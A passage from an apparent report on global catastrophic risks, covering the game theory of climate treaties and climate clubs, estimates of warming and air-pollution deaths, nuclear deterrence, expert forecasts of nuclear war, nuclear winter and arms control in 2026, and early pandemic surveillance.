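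The ten-player game, in which each unit given returns 0.3 to every player, illustrates this condition. If four players sign a treaty to give all 10 of their units, each ends with 12, compared with 10 if nobody gives. If one leaves, the other three would end with only 9 each by continuing, so they stop, and the one who left falls back to 10. Nobody therefore wants to leave. With five signatories, each ends with 15, but if one leaves, the other four still do better by continuing, and the one who left ends with 22. The treaty is therefore stable with four members but not with five.

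Changing the return on each unit changes the size of the treaty.

| Return to each player per unit given | Largest stable treaty | Total gain if all ten gave everything | Total gain with the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10 members | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 4 members | 200 | 80 |
| 0.6 | 2 members | 500 | 100 |

A treaty needs every member when cooperation is barely worthwhile, so a single departure would end it. When cooperation is very valuable, two players gain enough to continue cooperating without the rest, so the rest free-ride. Barrett proved that this inverse relationship between the gain from cooperation and the number of participants holds in a more general version of the game. He concluded that all the world's 200 or so countries can sustain full cooperation only if the total gain from it is small.

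Treaties with few parties can do better. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* gives the example of the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which succeeded with four countries. Governments can also get nearly every country to join a treaty by asking for little more than each would have done anyway. Almost every country joined the 2015 Paris Agreement, which lets each one write its own pledge. Countries generally obey the treaties they sign, but Barrett argues that this is of limited help because they can refuse to sign a demanding one.

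The exact numbers depend on simplifying assumptions, such as that countries are identical and cooperate either fully or not at all. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) lets members cooperate partially and finds that a small coalition could grow large over time. Governments in this model still have to choose between an agreement with few members who cooperate closely and one with many who cooperate less.

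### Climate clubs

Nordhaus proposed to escape this trade-off with a trade penalty. Members of a climate club would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of the emissions from producing them. For example, a country that sells the club $100 billion of goods a year might lose $2 billion a year by adopting the carbon price. A 3% tariff could cost it up to about $3 billion a year, so it could do better by joining.

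In Nordhaus's modelling, a 3% tariff gave countries a strong incentive to join a club with a carbon price of $25 a tonne, according to the Niskanen Center, a US think tank. Low tariffs worked for prices up to about $50 a tonne. They worked less well above that because, in his model, doubling the carbon price roughly quadruples what a country spends on cutting emissions, while the harm from the tariff stays the same.

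Tariffs also raise prices for the club's consumers, and excluded countries may retaliate. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) suggests demanding less of most countries. An inner group would set a high carbon price, and other countries would have to charge a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. In the paper's model, this cuts emissions four and a half times as much as countries would without coordination. However, the inner group consists of the United States and the European Union, and the United States has since left the Paris Agreement. A theory in which each country pursues its national interest has trouble explaining the United States' repeated reversals on climate policy.

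### Winners and losers at home

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that the main obstacle to climate policy is conflict between its winners and losers within each country, rather than free-riding. A carbon price may put a miner out of work and close a coal company's mines, but bring customers to a firm that installs solar panels. On this view, a government acts when the winners have more political power than the losers, and a powerful coal industry would fight a carbon tax even if every other country had one. Aklin and Mildenberger reviewed statistics, archives and interviews, and found that governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, whether or not a treaty to prevent free-riding was in force.

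If they are right, weak climate policy may not be a collective-action failure in the strict sense, because the coal company's owners prefer it. Those who gain from stronger policy could compensate the owners and still be better off. But a miner who gives up her job in return for twenty years of payments has to trust future governments to keep paying.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, object that the evidence doesn't test the free-riding theory. Aklin and Mildenberger assume that the theory predicts reciprocity between countries and inaction without a treaty, but standard models predict neither. In the ten-player game, a selfish player gives nothing whatever the others do, so there is no reciprocity. In Nordhaus's model, every country makes some cuts without a treaty, but too few. Aklin and Mildenberger replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding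 in Global Climate Politics* (2023). The objection is valid against their test, but it isn't evidence that free-riding is what holds governments back.

### Telling the two explanations apart

A better test would change one suspected cause, free-riding or domestic conflict, while the other stayed the same, and American politics comes close to this. The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. Domestic conflict explains these reversals much better than free-riding does, because the party in power changed while the country's share of the benefit from cutting emissions hardly did. In 2025 US emissions grew by 133 million tonnes, far more than any other country's, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*.

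Sweden also fits the free-riding theory poorly. It has taxed carbon since 1991 and now charges well over $100 a tonne on fuels such as petrol. Nordhaus's formula predicts a carbon price close to zero, because Sweden produces less than 1% of world output.

Chinese coal plants emit carbon dioxide, which warms the whole world, and fine particles, which mostly harm people in China. Between 2013 and 2020, particle pollution in China fell by roughly 40%, according to the University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index, while carbon dioxide emissions rose. The same government, dealing with the same industry, acted more firmly against the pollutant that mostly harmed its own citizens. The comparison is imperfect because filtering out particles costs much less than closing a plant, so owners had less reason to resist filters.

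Surveys give mixed evidence on whether public support for climate policy depends on what other countries do. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) surveyed people in 26 countries and found little support for cutting emissions only if others did the same, but more for economic sanctions against polluters. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reported experiments in ten countries, in which one government's pledges raised support for ambitious policy elsewhere only if they were unconditional. But *The social dilemma of climate policy*, a conference abstract about 604 people in Germany and the United States, reports that even people worried about climate change were reluctant to back policies they thought citizens of the other country opposed. That is consistent with free-riding, although people may also assume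 that foreigners share their own views.

The European Union has started a more direct test of how much incentives between states matter. Since January 2026 it has applied a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and some other goods, with a reduction for any carbon price already paid abroad. If exporting countries adopt carbon prices mainly to avoid the charge, those incentives matter a great deal. If their coal and steel industries still block carbon prices, a climate club would need more than tariffs.

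On present evidence, domestic conflict explains better than free-riding why similar countries behave differently and why countries adopt policies and later drop them. Free-riding explains why even a well-run government has only a weak national interest in making deep emissions cuts. Cheaper clean energy helps with both problems because it reduces the sacrifice and creates companies that want climate policy to continue.

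### Where present policies lead

UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Report compares what countries are doing with what they have promised. The 2026 edition estimates that the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, almost exactly the same as in 2024. Emissions growth has slowed from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

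The Mail & Guardian reports that warming could reach 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100 under current policies. It would be 2.6°C if countries kept all their pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also met their net-zero targets. The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C. UNEP now considers it impossible to avoid passing 1.5°C by a substantial margin. Staying as close as possible to that limit would require cutting emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but the pledges add up to a cut of between 11% and 15%.

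Projected warming under countries' pledges has risen since UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, which put it at 2.3–2.5°C. A co-author of the new edition attributed the increase to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions.

Warming could exceed these figures. In earlier editions, UNEP gave the level that warming had a 66% chance of staying below. If 2.8°C is the same kind of estimate, there is a one in three chance that warming will exceed it. *ONZ bije na alarm* (2026), an article on the Polish news site Interia, puts the risk of exceeding 3.4°C at 10% if the world stays roughly on its present course.

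### Deaths from dirty air

The *State of Global Air 2025*, by the Health Effects Institute, a US research organisation, attributes 7.9 million deaths in 2023 to air pollution, or about one death in eight. Fine particles outdoors accounted for about 4.9 million, and smoke from burning wood, dung or coal at home for about 2.8 million. The World Health Organization (WHO) usually gives a total of about 7 million a year. Researchers calculate these totals from estimates of how much pollution people breathe and how far it raises their risk of heart disease, stroke and lung disease. Many of the victims are old and lose years of life rather than decades.

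Replacing fossil fuels would prevent only some of these deaths, and researchers disagree about how many. *Source sector and fuel contributions to ambient PM2.5 and attributable mortality* (McDuffie et al., 2021) estimates about 1 million a year. *Air pollution deaths attributable to fossil fuels* (Lelieveld et al., 2023) estimates 5.1 million a year, using a different relationship between exposure and death.

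Most of the harm from air pollution occurs near the source, and smoke from cooking fires hardly travels at all. In *Transboundary health impacts of transported global air pollution and international trade*, Zhang and colleagues (2017) divided the world into 13 regions and traced where deadly particles came from. They attributed about 12% of the deaths to pollution emitted in another region. The share caused by pollution from another country must be higher, because most regions contain several countries.

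Free-riding between states can't explain most deaths from air pollution, because a government that cleans up its cities keeps most of the benefit at home and can tax or fine polluters without asking any other country. When a government fails to act, more likely reasons are weak enforcement, families too poor to buy a cleaner stove, or resistance from industry, farmers or drivers.

*How Much Carbon Pricing is in Countries' Own Interests?* (Parry, Veung and Heine, 2014) estimates what carbon price would benefit each of the 20 largest emitters, leaving aside any benefit to the climate. The average was $57.50 a tonne, mostly because burning less coal would reduce deaths from local air pollution. Most of these countries charge much less. Free-riding could explain why a government doesn't charge more than the price that benefits its own citizens, but there must be a domestic reason why it charges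 less.

### The risk of extreme warming

Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming caused by doubling the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body, gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5–4°C and a very likely range of 2–5°C. The range extends further above the best estimate than below it, partly because of feedbacks. A doubling would cause about 1.2°C of warming by itself, but a warmer world has less ice to reflect sunlight and more water vapour to trap heat. If each degree of warming leads to a further *f* degrees through such feedbacks, the total is

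warming = 1.2 / (1 − *f*)

Doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C without feedbacks and by 1.2°C/(1 − *f*) with them, where *f* is the strength of the feedbacks. Warming is therefore 2°C if *f* is 0.4, 3°C if it is 0.6, and 6°C if it is 0.8. *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) uses this formula to argue that even good measurements of the feedbacks leave some chance of very high warming.

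The economist Martin Weitzman worked out what such a chance could mean for policy in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Expected harm is the harm at each level of warming multiplied by that level's probability, then summed. If each extra degree is half as likely as the one before but three times as harmful, it adds 1.5 times as much expected harm, and the total grows without limit. If harm rose by only 50% with each degree, the total would stay finite. Weitzman argued that limited data about extremes leave us with a "fat tail", in which probabilities fall slowly as warming increases. He combined this with the usual assumption that a loss hurts more the less people have left, and showed that the expected loss could be infinite.

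Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that Weitzman's result holds only under special conditions. The tail must be sufficiently fat, and the loss of welfare must have no upper limit. People don't behave as if their own deaths were infinitely bad, since they accept small risks of death in exchange for money or convenience. If the loss is limited, its expected value depends on the limit and on probabilities that nobody knows well. An infinite expected loss also wouldn't help rank dangers, because the same reasoning could give an infinite value to several of them. Weitzman's argument still matters if the loss is finite, because a study that considers only the most likely warming can miss a large part of the expected harm.

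In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had neglected warming above 3°C and the ways it could lead to societal collapse or even human extinction. They proposed studying famine, extreme weather, war and disease together. In one scenario with high emissions and rapid population growth, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million now. Kemp and colleagues did not estimate the probability of collapse.

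Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that researchers already pay too much attention to extreme emissions scenarios, which have become implausible. UNEP's projections support them on emissions. But Kemp's group also asked how societies would respond to a given level of warming, which lower emissions forecasts don't answer. On the present course, 3°C is well within the plausible range, and there is little evidence about how several food-producing regions and their neighbours would cope with it at the same time.

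### Many deaths, little chance of extinction

The WHO estimated in 2014 that climate change would cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from undernutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. The estimate leaves out war and economic collapse. *The Mortality Cost of Carbon* (Bressler 2021) projected 83 million extra deaths by 2100 on a path where warming reaches 4.1°C, well above UNEP's current projection.

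Human extinction would require the death of everyone, including people in cool, rich and remote places. Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An Adaptability Limit to Climate Change Due to Heat Stress*, calculated that some regions would become too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors after about 7°C of warming. With 11–12°C of warming, those regions would expand to include the places where most people now live. Parts of the world would still be habitable, though famine and conflict could kill a great many people with far less warming.

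A danger can therefore rank high for expected deaths and low for extinction risk. Bressler's estimate of 83 million deaths is about the number we would expect from a 1% chance of killing everyone alive today. If air pollution kept killing 7.9 million people a year until 2100, it would kill about 580 million in total, about as many as we would expect from a 7% chance of killing everyone. Yet nobody expects air pollution to cause human extinction. Someone who gives great weight to future generations will care far more about the 7% chance of extinction than about the same expected number of deaths from air pollution, because extinction would also prevent all future lives.

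The main reason to doubt climate change's low ranking as an extinction risk is that it could do harm indirectly. Warming might make states poorer, displace their people and cause conflict between them over water or food. If a drought helped to start a nuclear war, the deaths could be counted under both climate change and nuclear war, just as deaths from a pathogen designed with AI could be counted under both AI and pandemics.

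## Nuclear weapons

A government can cut emissions while others don't without becoming more likely to be invaded, though it bears the cost. But if it gives up its nuclear weapons while a rival keeps them, it could face attack or blackmail. Fear can therefore keep arsenals in place even when no government wants a war and all of them would be safer with fewer weapons.

### How one state's defence becomes another's threat

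The political scientist Robert Jervis explained the problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Suppose country A builds missiles because it fears an attack by country B. B can count the missiles, but it can't see A's motives or know who will govern A in ten years, so it builds missiles too. A takes this as proof that its fears were justified and builds more, and both countries spend a great deal of money without becoming safer.

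Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Forts cause little alarm because they can't cross a border. But if tanks are the best protection, a peaceful country needs the same weapons as an aggressor, and each side may feel safer attacking than waiting.

Nuclear weapons fit this scheme oddly because no country can reliably stop a large missile attack on its cities, so its protection comes from being able to retaliate. A submarine that can destroy cities in retaliation but can't find the enemy's submarines is defensive in Jervis's sense. A missile shield can be threatening, because its owner might strike first and then block whatever the weakened enemy fired back. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this logic in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting such shields. The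 United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

### Why fear can start a war

Putting several warheads on each missile is a cheap way to enlarge an arsenal, but it gives an advantage to whichever side fires first. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in underground silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys 50 silos and has no missiles left, while the other side still has 50. If every missile carries three, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 67 missiles and still have 33.

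In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how each side's fear of a surprise attack gives the other more reason to fear one. Suppose a country would lose 100 if the enemy struck first, 60 if it struck first itself, and nothing if neither struck. It then does better to strike if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 60%, and the enemy can make the same calculation. This is a stag hunt, since both sides prefer peace but each would rather strike first than be struck. Submarines reduce the danger because they allow a country to retaliate after being attacked. If the threat of retaliation raised the loss from striking first to 95, a country would have to be more than 95% sure of an attack before striking made sense.

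A country that fears an attack would destroy the missiles in its silos can also plan to launch on warning, which means firing them after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads land. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so leaders would have only minutes to decide. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that states keep 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

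A false alarm is more dangerous when leaders already expect an attack. Suppose that in calm times they expect a real attack once in 1,000 years and a convincing false alarm once in 10 years. Only about 1% of convincing alarms would then be real. During a crisis, the same leaders might think there was a 10% chance of an attack that week. The chance of a false alarm in any one week is still only about 0.2%, so they would conclude that an alarm from the same faulty sensor was about 98% likely to be real.

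Leaders also create danger on purpose. A threat to start a nuclear war over a small dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. But a leader can pressure the other side to back down by raising the chance that somebody loses control, for example by putting forces on alert or sending ships into contested waters. Schelling called this brinkmanship. It is a game of chicken in which both drivers may intend to swerve and still crash. If each crisis had a 2% chance of causing nuclear war, the chance of war across ten crises would be about 18%.

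### The case that deterrence works

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make states careful. Many of the leaders who went to war in 1914 expected to win quickly. A leader facing a nuclear-armed enemy can't expect that, and doesn't need a precise forecast to know it. If a conquest is worth as much as one city, a 10% chance of losing twenty cities makes the expected loss twice the gain. A country also doesn't have to match its rival's arsenal once enough of its own weapons would survive an attack, so the arms race can stop. China, for example, kept a far smaller arsenal than either superpower for decades.

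On this view, deterrence is a form of cooperation in which each side holds back because the other can retaliate. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals for more than forty years without going to war with each other. Abolishing nuclear weapons might bring back large conventional wars, and countries would still know how to build the weapons. In a serious crisis, disarmed countries might race to rebuild them, and the first to succeed would have a reason to use its weapons before the others caught up.

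Scott Sagan, another political scientist, replied in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that leaders may be deterred but organisations still make mistakes, and that military units have reasons to hide them. Deterrence also doesn't prevent all fighting. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought over Kargil, in Kashmir, the following year. Some strategists think nuclear weapons encourage small wars by making each side confident that the other won't escalate. The long peace between great powers could also be partly due to trade, alliances and memories of the Second World War.

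The case for deterrence is strongest when a leader is calmly deciding whether to start a war, and weakest when a launch is a mistake. It also depends on how long deterrence has to work. If deterrence had a 0.25% chance of failing each year, most people would never see it fail, but it would fail on average once in 400 years. Nuclear weapons could therefore have prevented several conventional wars and still be leading towards a much worse one.

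### What past crises and false alarms can tell us

One way to estimate the probability of nuclear war is to count the occasions when it seemed close. In November 1979, a training exercise loaded into American warning computers looked like a large Soviet attack, until officers checked other sensors and found no missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the report was a false alarm.

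Such stories show how a war could start, but not how likely it was. Suppose there were ten comparable incidents. If each had a 5% chance of ending in nuclear war, there was a 60% chance that all ten would end peacefully. If each had a 20% chance, that chance was still 11%. The record is therefore weak evidence about risks below 20% per incident. The list of incidents is also unreliable, because governments have kept some secret and writers may include others that were never very dangerous.

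A peaceful ending is equally hard to interpret. A believer in deterrence can argue that Petrov's caution was to be expected from someone who knew the consequences of a mistake, while a pessimist can argue that a less cautious officer might have been on duty.

Like humanity's long record of avoiding extinction, the record without nuclear war since 1945 may be biased, because only survivors can study it. But most nuclear wars would leave many survivors, so the bias should be smaller than it is for extinction. At a risk of 0.25% a year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war is 82%. At 3% a year it is 9%, so the record favours the lower rate by about nine to one. If a nuclear war would have halved the number of people alive today, the share of people who would look back on 81 years without one is 90% at the lower rate and 16% at the higher rate, and the ratio falls to between five and six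 to one. The record is still evidence against a high risk, but it is weak evidence on whether the risk is 0.25% or 1% a year, since even without the correction it favours the lower rate by less than two to one.

### Breaking a war into steps

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modeled the risk that a country wrongly concludes it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. They used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back through the events that would have to happen first. Their model combines the rate of false alarms, the chance that the countries are in a crisis, and the chance that leaders would respond to a false alarm by launching.

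With invented numbers, two serious false alarms a year, a crisis 5% of the time and a 2% chance of launching in response would give

2 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.002, or 0.2% a year

A fault tree for inadvertent nuclear war shows where a remedy would help. Halving either the number of false alarms or the time spent in crisis halves the estimated probability of war. But the estimate is only as reliable as its least certain input. The United States has published some figures on false alarms, but nobody has data on how often leaders launch in response to one, because none ever has. If the chance of a launch could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%, the estimated probability of inadvertent war could be anywhere from 0.02% to 2% a year. The steps may also be connected, since a crisis could cause more false alarms and make leaders more likely to believe them. The method also leaves out deliberate war.

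Experts can supply the missing numbers, but they disagree enormously. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 experts attended workshops on imaginary crises in 2029 involving the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that it would escalate from one level to the next, such as from a nuclear alert to the use of a nuclear weapon in the region. The researchers found "an extraordinary level of uncertainty", which they attributed mainly to real disagreement about how escalation works. In a March 2022 exercise they also describe, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their estimates ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion.

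### What experts and superforecasters expect

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts, run by the Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network, a group that works on reducing nuclear risk. In it, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts) estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters.

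The table compares these forecasts with earlier ones that Williams and colleagues collected. The yearly rates for 2024 are calculated by assuming a constant hazard over almost 21 years.

| Survey | Event | Median probability | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
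| 110 nuclear experts, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths before 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths before 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 401 members of the public, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths before 2045 | 10% | 0.5% |

The fall from 2.2% to 0.25% doesn't show that the world became safer, because a single bomb in one city might count as a nuclear attack in the 2005 survey but kill far fewer than 10 million people. The decade after 2005 passed without a nuclear attack, but that doesn't prove the surveyed experts wrong, since they had given that outcome an 80% chance.

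The experts disagreed widely about the risk behind the rate of 0.25% a year. The middle half gave probabilities from 1% to 18.5%, which correspond to yearly rates from 0.05% to about 1%. A constant rate also ignores the difference between a quiet year and a year with a war over Taiwan. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25%, and those who answered that question would typically have more than doubled their forecast of nuclear catastrophe if they knew the invasion would happen. Extending the 0.25% rate to a century gives 22%, but nobody in the survey made that forecast. The rate also doesn't show how far above 10 million the deaths might go.

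Forecasters who gave low probabilities often relied on deterrence, noting that nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and arguing that most leaders are rational enough to avoid disaster. Those who gave high probabilities cited conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of weapons and the decline of arms control. Superforecasters have shown skill mainly on questions that were settled within months, so their record doesn't prove that they are right about 2045. The experts may know more about missiles and doctrine, but people who worry about nuclear war may be more likely to study it.

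### Which policies might lower the risk

Williams and colleagues asked how much six general policies would reduce the probability of catastrophe, leaving aside what adopting them would reveal about relations between countries.

| Policy | Reduction according to the median expert | Reduction according to the median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% |
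| Reviews by each state of how it might launch by mistake | 20% | 10% |
| Rules for AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 7% |
| Ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests | 10% | 5% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% |
| Treaty to stop making material for bombs | 9% | 3% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% |

The most popular policies were the communications network and the safety reviews, neither of which requires anyone to give up weapons. Supporters of the network cited the Cuban missile crisis, when leaders struggled to communicate quickly. Sceptics replied that some states have ignored existing hotlines. A few respondents thought that ending the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons would increase the risk by slowing decisions and making American threats less credible.

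The median expert gave only a 15% chance that governments would set up the network, rising to 25% if a non-profit group received $500 million to promote it. The median expert estimated that the network would reduce the probability of catastrophe by 0.85 percentage points. Together, these medians imply that the money would save an expected 8,500 lives if a catastrophe killed 10 million people, at a cost of about $60,000 per life. The superforecasters' medians imply about $600,000 per life. Combining medians this way is crude, and the cost per life would be much lower in a larger war.

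### Famine and the dispute over soot

Most victims of a large nuclear war might live far from any explosion. Burning cities produce soot, which absorbs sunlight. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years, making the ground below darker and colder. Scientists named this effect "nuclear winter" in the 1980s.

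Lili Xia and colleagues (*Nature Food*, 2022) combined climate, crop and fishery models to calculate how much food would remain after a nuclear war. They assumed countries would stop trading food.

| War | Soot in the upper atmosphere | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
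| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, Russia and allies, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The larger wars in the table are extreme scenarios. India and Pakistan together have fewer than 500 warheads, and the 4,400 weapons in the last row exceed the 4,012 warheads that Kristensen and Korda estimate all nuclear-armed states had deployed in January 2026. The results also depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which Xia and colleagues took as an input to their models.

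In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fire from a nuclear explosion and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause a nuclear winter. Alan Robock and other climate scientists objected that the simulated area contained too little fuel and that the simulation ended too soon. Evidence from real fires is mixed. Hiroshima had a firestorm but Nagasaki did not. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 stayed low, contrary to some predictions, but smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 reached the stratosphere and rose further as the sun heated it.

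Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that university scientists tend to predict severe cooling, while weapons-laboratory scientists tend to doubt it. He suggests that the laboratories benefit if a nuclear first strike seems usable, and severe cooling would make one suicidal even without retaliation. The laboratories' possible incentives are a reason to want independent checks, but they aren't evidence about how high the soot would rise.

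The US Congress asked for such a check, but the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) did not settle the dispute. The committee reviewed existing research, excluding radioactive fallout, and did no modelling of its own. It proposed that future studies examine wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, along with a single explosion. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their emissions, and in how ecosystems and societies would respond. If estimates of the amount of fuel, the fraction that becomes soot and the fraction of soot that reaches the stratosphere could each be three times too high or too low, the estimate of soot in the stratosphere could be 27 times too high or too low, because the errors multiply. A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

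A famine that kills billions seems a serious possibility after a large nuclear war, but it is not an established result. More than 2 billion people would survive even in Xia's worst case, some of them in countries such as Australia that could still feed themselves and might be able to rebuild. Uncertainty about the death toll makes nuclear war hard to compare with steadier harms. If the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 0.25% a year, as the experts estimated, the average catastrophe would have to kill about 3 billion people for expected deaths per year to match those from air pollution.

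### From deep cuts to no limits

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and an estimated 12,187 in January 2026, a fall of more than 80%. Fear and rivalry evidently don't always prevent large cuts. A treaty in 1987 abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and another in 1991 cut long-range weapons. Both treaties allowed inspections, which gave each side evidence that the other was complying. In September 1991, without a treaty, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps within days. These agreements and cuts were easier to make because the Cold War was ending.

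The total number of nuclear warheads in the world is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. Kristensen and Korda estimate that military stockpiles contained 9,745 warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. China's arsenal grew from around 600 to 620 over the same period. Fewer warheads limit the damage a war could do, but may not make war much less likely if the remaining weapons are vulnerable or on high alert.

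The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Inspections had already stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Woolf (2026) points out in *Four options for arms control after New START* that the two countries lost both the limits and the monitoring that had helped them avoid the worst-case assumptions about each other that drive a security dilemma.

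President Vladimir Putin offered to respect New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump turned him down and asked for a treaty that included China, which refused. In May, a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, ended without agreement, the third review conference in a row to do so. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to a dispute over Iran. Negotiators had already removed a call for a successor to New START from the draft, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

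On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the declaration useful but "woefully insufficient", because the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held nuclear discussions since 2010 without tangible results. It proposes that all five freeze the size of their nuclear forces.

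A freeze would leave China far behind the United States and Russia, which is one reason China might refuse. Equal limits would require either a large Chinese build-up or very deep American and Russian cuts. Some American strategists want forces large enough to deter Russia and China at the same time. If that means having as many warheads as both combined, Russia can't follow the same rule, because the United States and Russia can't each have as many warheads as the other plus China unless China has none.

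## Pandemics, natural and engineered

Pandemic prevention should be easier to agree on than disarmament, because a country that gets better at spotting new diseases makes its neighbours safer, whereas one that builds missiles frightens them. But much of the benefit of prevention goes to other countries, and governments tend to spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest once it ends.

### Why the world hears about outbreaks late

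In 2003 one person at a Hong Kong hotel infected ten others with SARS, a new lung disease. Six of them then flew to five countries, and Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto had outbreaks within days of Hong Kong's first reported case, according to Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a chapter in a World Bank volume. A virus can spread worldwide from any country that fails to notice it, so disease surveillance is close to a weakest-link good.

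Disease surveillance is very weak in some countries. Madhav and colleagues compare the COVID-19 deaths that countries reported in 2020 and 2021 with WHO's estimates of how many more people died than usual. The estimate was 1.1 times the reported number in the United States, 8.5 times in sub-Saharan Africa and 10 times in India. Not all the extra deaths were from COVID-19, but a health system that misses most deaths from a disease everyone is looking for is unlikely to catch the first cases of an unknown one. Rich countries would gain by paying for better surveillance in poor ones, but each would rather another rich country paid.

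A government that spots an outbreak may have reasons not to report it. The economist Larry Summers notes in *Using the lessons of economics to stop global pandemics before they start* that Mexico's tourism fell by 43% during the 2009 swine flu outbreak and that its pork industry lost millions of dollars. In November 2021, South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the coronavirus. Within days, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa, although the variant had already spread elsewhere.

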